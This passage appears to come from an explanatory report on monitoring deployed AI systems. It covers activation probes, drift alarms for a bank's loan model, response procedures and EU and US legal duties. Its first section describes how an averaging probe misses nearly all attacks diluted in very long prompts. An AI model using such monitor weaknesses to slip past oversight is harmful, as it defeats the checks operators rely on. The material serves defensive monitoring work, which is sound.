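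Whether a probe can stop a request depends on how the operator connects it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that supports two arrangements. An *inline* probe runs during text generation and can end a request partway through. With vLLM, a common program for serving language models, at least one more token usually appears before the model stops. An *asynchronous* probe runs separately, so it doesn't slow the model down, but it can only record what happened. The operator also has to decide whether a request should continue if an inline probe takes too long. Khatri warns that a probe should never be the only safety control.

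Probes are themselves vulnerable to input shift. Kramár and colleagues tested a simple probe that averages its score over all tokens. It missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts but 99.1% in very long ones. If 1,000 harmful tokens each score 10 points above normal in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average rises by only about 0.01. Their better designs rely on the highest-scoring parts of the prompt instead. A model update can also make a probe less accurate, because the same activations may no longer mean the same thing.

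Even an operator with a good probe needs a slower monitor that tracks whole windows of data. For example, if the share of very long prompts grows from 1% to 20%, the operator should retest the probe on them. For language models, input or activation monitors are currently more practical than explanation monitors, because attributions are hard to compare across texts of different lengths.

### From alarm to response

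An explanation monitor becomes more informative when the operator compares its alarms with those from inputs and predictions. The table shows what different combinations suggest for the bank's loan model:

| Inputs | Attributions | Predictions | Likely situation | Who acts first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One column changes suddenly | The same feature changes | Often change | Broken data feed | Data engineers check for missing values and recent software changes |
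| Many columns change | Several features change | Usually change | New population | The model's owner checks accuracy on the new applicants |
| No change | Change | May change | New model version or different explanation settings | The model's owner repeats the probe-set test |
| Change | No change | No change | Shift in a column the model ignores | An analyst checks whether that column varied in the training data |
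| Change | Change | No change | Effects that cancel out in the scores | The model's owner checks accuracy on the new mix of applicants |
| No change | No change | Change | A constant added to every score, or a change in correlation | The model's owner compares scores on the probe set |
| No change | No change | No change, but defaults rise | Concept shift | Risk managers adjust lending rules until the bank can retrain |

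The table gives starting points for an investigation but doesn't establish the cause. In the third row, for example, the inputs may have changed in a way that column-by-column tests can't detect. It can also be hard to tell a broken feed from a new population, as in the earlier music-service example.

Google Cloud lists other causes to check, including changes in what the system logs, seasonal behaviour, and updates to another model that supplies one of the features. Such an update is easy to overlook because the bank's own model and database haven't changed. For example, if a separate model estimates each applicant's income and its owner updates it, the same person may appear to earn 20% less.

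The bank could respond to an alarm in this order:

1. The analyst on duty repeats the calculation with the stored background data and settings, to rule out a fault in the monitor.
2. The analyst runs the probe set through the live model. Different scores or attributions point to a changed model.
3. Data engineers review every change to the data feeds since the last normal window.
4. If the cause is still unclear, the model's owner looks for early evidence about accuracy, such as missed payments in the first few months.
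5. A manager with the authority to stop the model decides whether to keep using it, restore the old version, retrain it or send applications to loan officers.
6. After fixing the fault, the bank rescores the applications it affected and reconsiders decisions that would have been different.

The right remedy in the fifth step depends on the cause. Restoring the old version helps if an update caused the problem, but it doesn't fix a broken data feed, because the old version would receive the same bad data. Retraining helps with a new population once the bank has enough outcomes from it. If a harmless seasonal change set off the alarm, the bank should leave the model alone and add the season to its reference data.

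Some of these steps can run automatically. Microsoft's tool, for example, can start a retraining job when accuracy falls below a threshold. Automatic retraining after an attribution alarm is riskier, because the new data may be wrong. If a failed feed recorded zero debt for half of the applicants, a model retrained on those records would underestimate the effect of debt. A safer automatic response is to send the affected applications to loan officers until someone finds the cause.

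### Legal duties to monitor

In the European Union, the AI Act divides the work between the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Assessing people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. Suppose the bank buys its model from a vendor. Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the model's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires the bank to monitor the model in use, following the vendor's instructions. If the bank has reason to believe that the model poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend its use. (A bank can meet the monitoring duty in Article 26 by complying with EU rules on the internal governance of financial institutions.)

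These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Neither article mentions explanation monitoring. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but a bank can explain each decision without comparing this year's explanations with last year's. A vendor could still make explanation monitoring part of the bank's duties by including it in the instructions for use.

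In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the agency's final guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, in which a manufacturer sets out future updates to its model and how it will test and monitor them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application, as long as it follows the plan exactly. If the plan included an attribution check, the manufacturer would have to carry it out.

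A broader document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of a device. It includes recommendations on how manufacturers should describe their monitoring of performance after release, according to an FDA statement quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. The document dates from January 2025 and was still a draft in May 2026, according to an industry guide (Chen, 2026). Its recommendations are not binding, so it can't make explanation monitoring compulsory.

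The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary standards, has so far focused on describing the problem. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three practitioner workshops and a literature review. It lists gaps and open questions in monitoring but sets no requirements, and it reports that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on which methods to use.
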